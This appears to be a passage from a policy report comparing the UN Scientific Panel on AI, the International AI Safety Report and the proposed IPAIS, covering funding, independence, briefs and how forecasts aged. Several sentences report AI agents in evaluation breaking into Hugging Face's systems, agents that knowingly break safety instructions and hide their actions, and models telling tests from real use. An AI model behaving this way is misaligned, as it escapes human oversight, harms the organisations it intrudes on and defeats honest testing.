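The preliminary report acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network had argued in 2024 for philanthropic start-up money, and such money helped pay for this UN body from its first year.

The sharpest criticism of these arrangements came a week later from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They complained that the report names its donors but does not state amounts or conditions, or separate money from in-kind help. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

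Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel's practice is closest to the IPCC's, since members must disclose their interests but the public does not see the forms. Adding a committee that could tell a member to stay out of a discussion would bring the UN panel up to the IPCC's standard. Tucker and colleagues want both the committee and full publication, because the panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few firms.

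They also noted that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, yet its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel has little choice at present, but it could mark these sources, as Bengio's other report does with asterisks.

Another question was whether governments filter the text. According to the preliminary report, the panel has full discretion over the content. Its FAQ rules out UN approval, and the panel repeated the point in September. Governments can still exert pressure through appointments and money, which is why Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling donations so that nobody could link one country's contribution to one report.

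Salvaggio (2026) makes a different complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argues that the panel's description of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" hides the people who design and train them, and that governments may copy this wording. He concedes that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. The panel also writes at length about the few companies that control frontier models, so the omission matters most if a legislator copies the definition without the rest of the report.

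In September the debate turned to the panel's ties to investors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A form that asks only about a member's own salary and shares can easily miss such indirect ties. Schmidt's investments had raised the same problem more directly in 2023.

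#### Briefs between the annual reports

The panel may publish thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The simplest lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The more serious worry was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

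A later brief, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, dated 20 November in the network's library, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. It says that developing frontier models is only one of several routes. Systems designed for single tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits, and countries can work with native speakers to test how well a model handles their languages. The panel covered both sides of the 2023 dispute over scope in two briefs a few weeks apart, and neither subject delayed the other.

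However, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the faster briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel published the September brief unedited so that world leaders would have it at their meeting in New York.

### A separate commission for executives

Company leaders have their own forum in the UN system, the AI for Good Global Commission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, convened the commission and set its first meeting for 8 July 2026 in Geneva. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, co-chair it. Other members include Andy Jassy of Amazon, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the president of Estonia and the head of the ITU. Common Dreams, drawing on reporting by Axios, described the commission as full of Big Tech executives.

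The meeting took place the day after governments finished discussing the scientific panel's report in the same city. Keeping the two groups apart is cleaner than the IPAIS arrangement, in which people who ran AI companies helped design the scientific body. But they are not completely separate. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs the commission while its chief scientist sits on the panel, and the ITU supplies some of the panel's secretariat. A government that hears from executives the day after reading a cautious report may also give the executives more weight because they can offer it investment.

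### The three bodies side by side

| | IPAIS, as proposed | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society; no rule on who picks them | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | No vote on the text | 29 countries nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Nominate candidates and vote on the list, but do not approve the text |
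| Role of companies | Staff can be members; companies supply information | 18 companies reviewed the 2026 draft | Four members have their main jobs at large US technology companies |
| Scope | Safety and security | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain |
| Access to unpublished data | Voluntary sharing, with protection for intellectual property | No special access | No special access |
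| Funding | Undecided | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila provide the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The two later bodies differ most from the 2023 designs on unpublished data. Both summarise existing research, and neither has anything like the IPAIS scheme for winning companies' confidence. A company employee on the UN panel may know about unreleased models, but they have no evident way to share that knowledge without breaking a duty to their employer.

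The two later bodies come closer to the IPAIS proposal on the role of governments. Neither gives governments a vote on the text of its reports, even though one of them belongs to the UN. But governments nominate people to both, which gives the reports an official standing that a privately founded panel would have lacked.

### Resemblance and influence

There is little evidence that IPAIS shaped its successors, though the table may suggest it did. Bengio and colleagues trace their report to the mandate from the Bletchley Park summit, which opened five days after Carnegie published the IPAIS proposal. The proposal therefore had little time to affect what the governments decided. The UN panel's FAQ credits the Global Digital Compact and the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and does not mention IPAIS.

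Some of the same people and organisations reappear. Cuéllar, one of the seven authors, informally reviewed the 2026 edition, and RAND and Carnegie both reviewed it as organisations. Carnegie staff were also among its writers and senior advisers. Other informal reviewers included Allan Dafoe and Miles Brundage, who had helped write the proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI. These links show that people from the 2023 groups commented on an existing report, but not that anyone copied a design. All the groups had also studied the IPCC, which is enough to explain a shared rule such as the ban on recommending policies.

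Bengio, who co-wrote the Commission proposal, is the most likely personal link between the 2023 designs and the bodies set up since. Like the proposed Commission, the UN panel has a wide scope and a majority of scientists. However, no document credits the Commission, and the UN panel lacks its most distinctive feature, a governing body of states.

The two existing bodies have influenced each other. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio says his team narrowed the scope partly to complement the UN panel. This brings the two bodies close to the two-report arrangement that Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024, though Bengio does not cite them. The UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait and risk acting too late.

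Two of the panel's other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to Bengio's report. Because the two bodies share people and sources, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the February edition had misjudged a risk, the July report could easily have repeated the mistake.

### How a yearly report held up in 2026

By November 2026, some of what the February edition said about capabilities was badly out of date, since its evidence stops before December 2025.

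Its figures aged fastest. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. In July the UN panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour in December 2025 would become between about one and a half and nearly three and a half hours by November 2026. The best models exceeded that range, and by November they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is inexact because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but an official who relied on the half-hour figure would have planned for much weaker systems.

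The number of users also changed quickly. The February edition put it at 700 million or more a week, and in July the UN panel put it at over a billion.

In February, the evidence on loss of control came largely from laboratory studies and theory. After the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio, who chaired the yearly report, said that the conditions researchers had long warned about had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Anyone who consulted only the report that autumn would have missed this new kind of evidence.

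Governments also acted before the next edition came out. Tucker and colleagues, who object to how officials used their discretion, recount that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. An edition that stopped at December 2025 could not have covered what those two models were able to do.

The February edition's more general judgements held up better. It said that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research, and that range was wide enough to include what happened. It also warned that tests before release had become less reliable because models had learned to tell a test from real use. By November, a government that had prepared for the fast end of the range would have been in a reasonable position, unlike one that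 had relied on the measurements.

Shorter updates are more practical than publishing the whole report more often, which would put a heavy load on people who mostly have other jobs. Bengio's team issued two in the autumn of 2025, between the first and second editions of its report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended that each of the UN panel's working groups report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent subjects as preliminary drafts. The panel took much the same approach with its September brief, which it published unedited within months of the incident.

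Faster publication only helps with information outsiders can get. IPAIS might have learned about a new model before its release if the developer had chosen to share the information, but both existing bodies have to wait until someone publishes it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, when it will be assessing models that, as of December 2026, only their developers have seen.
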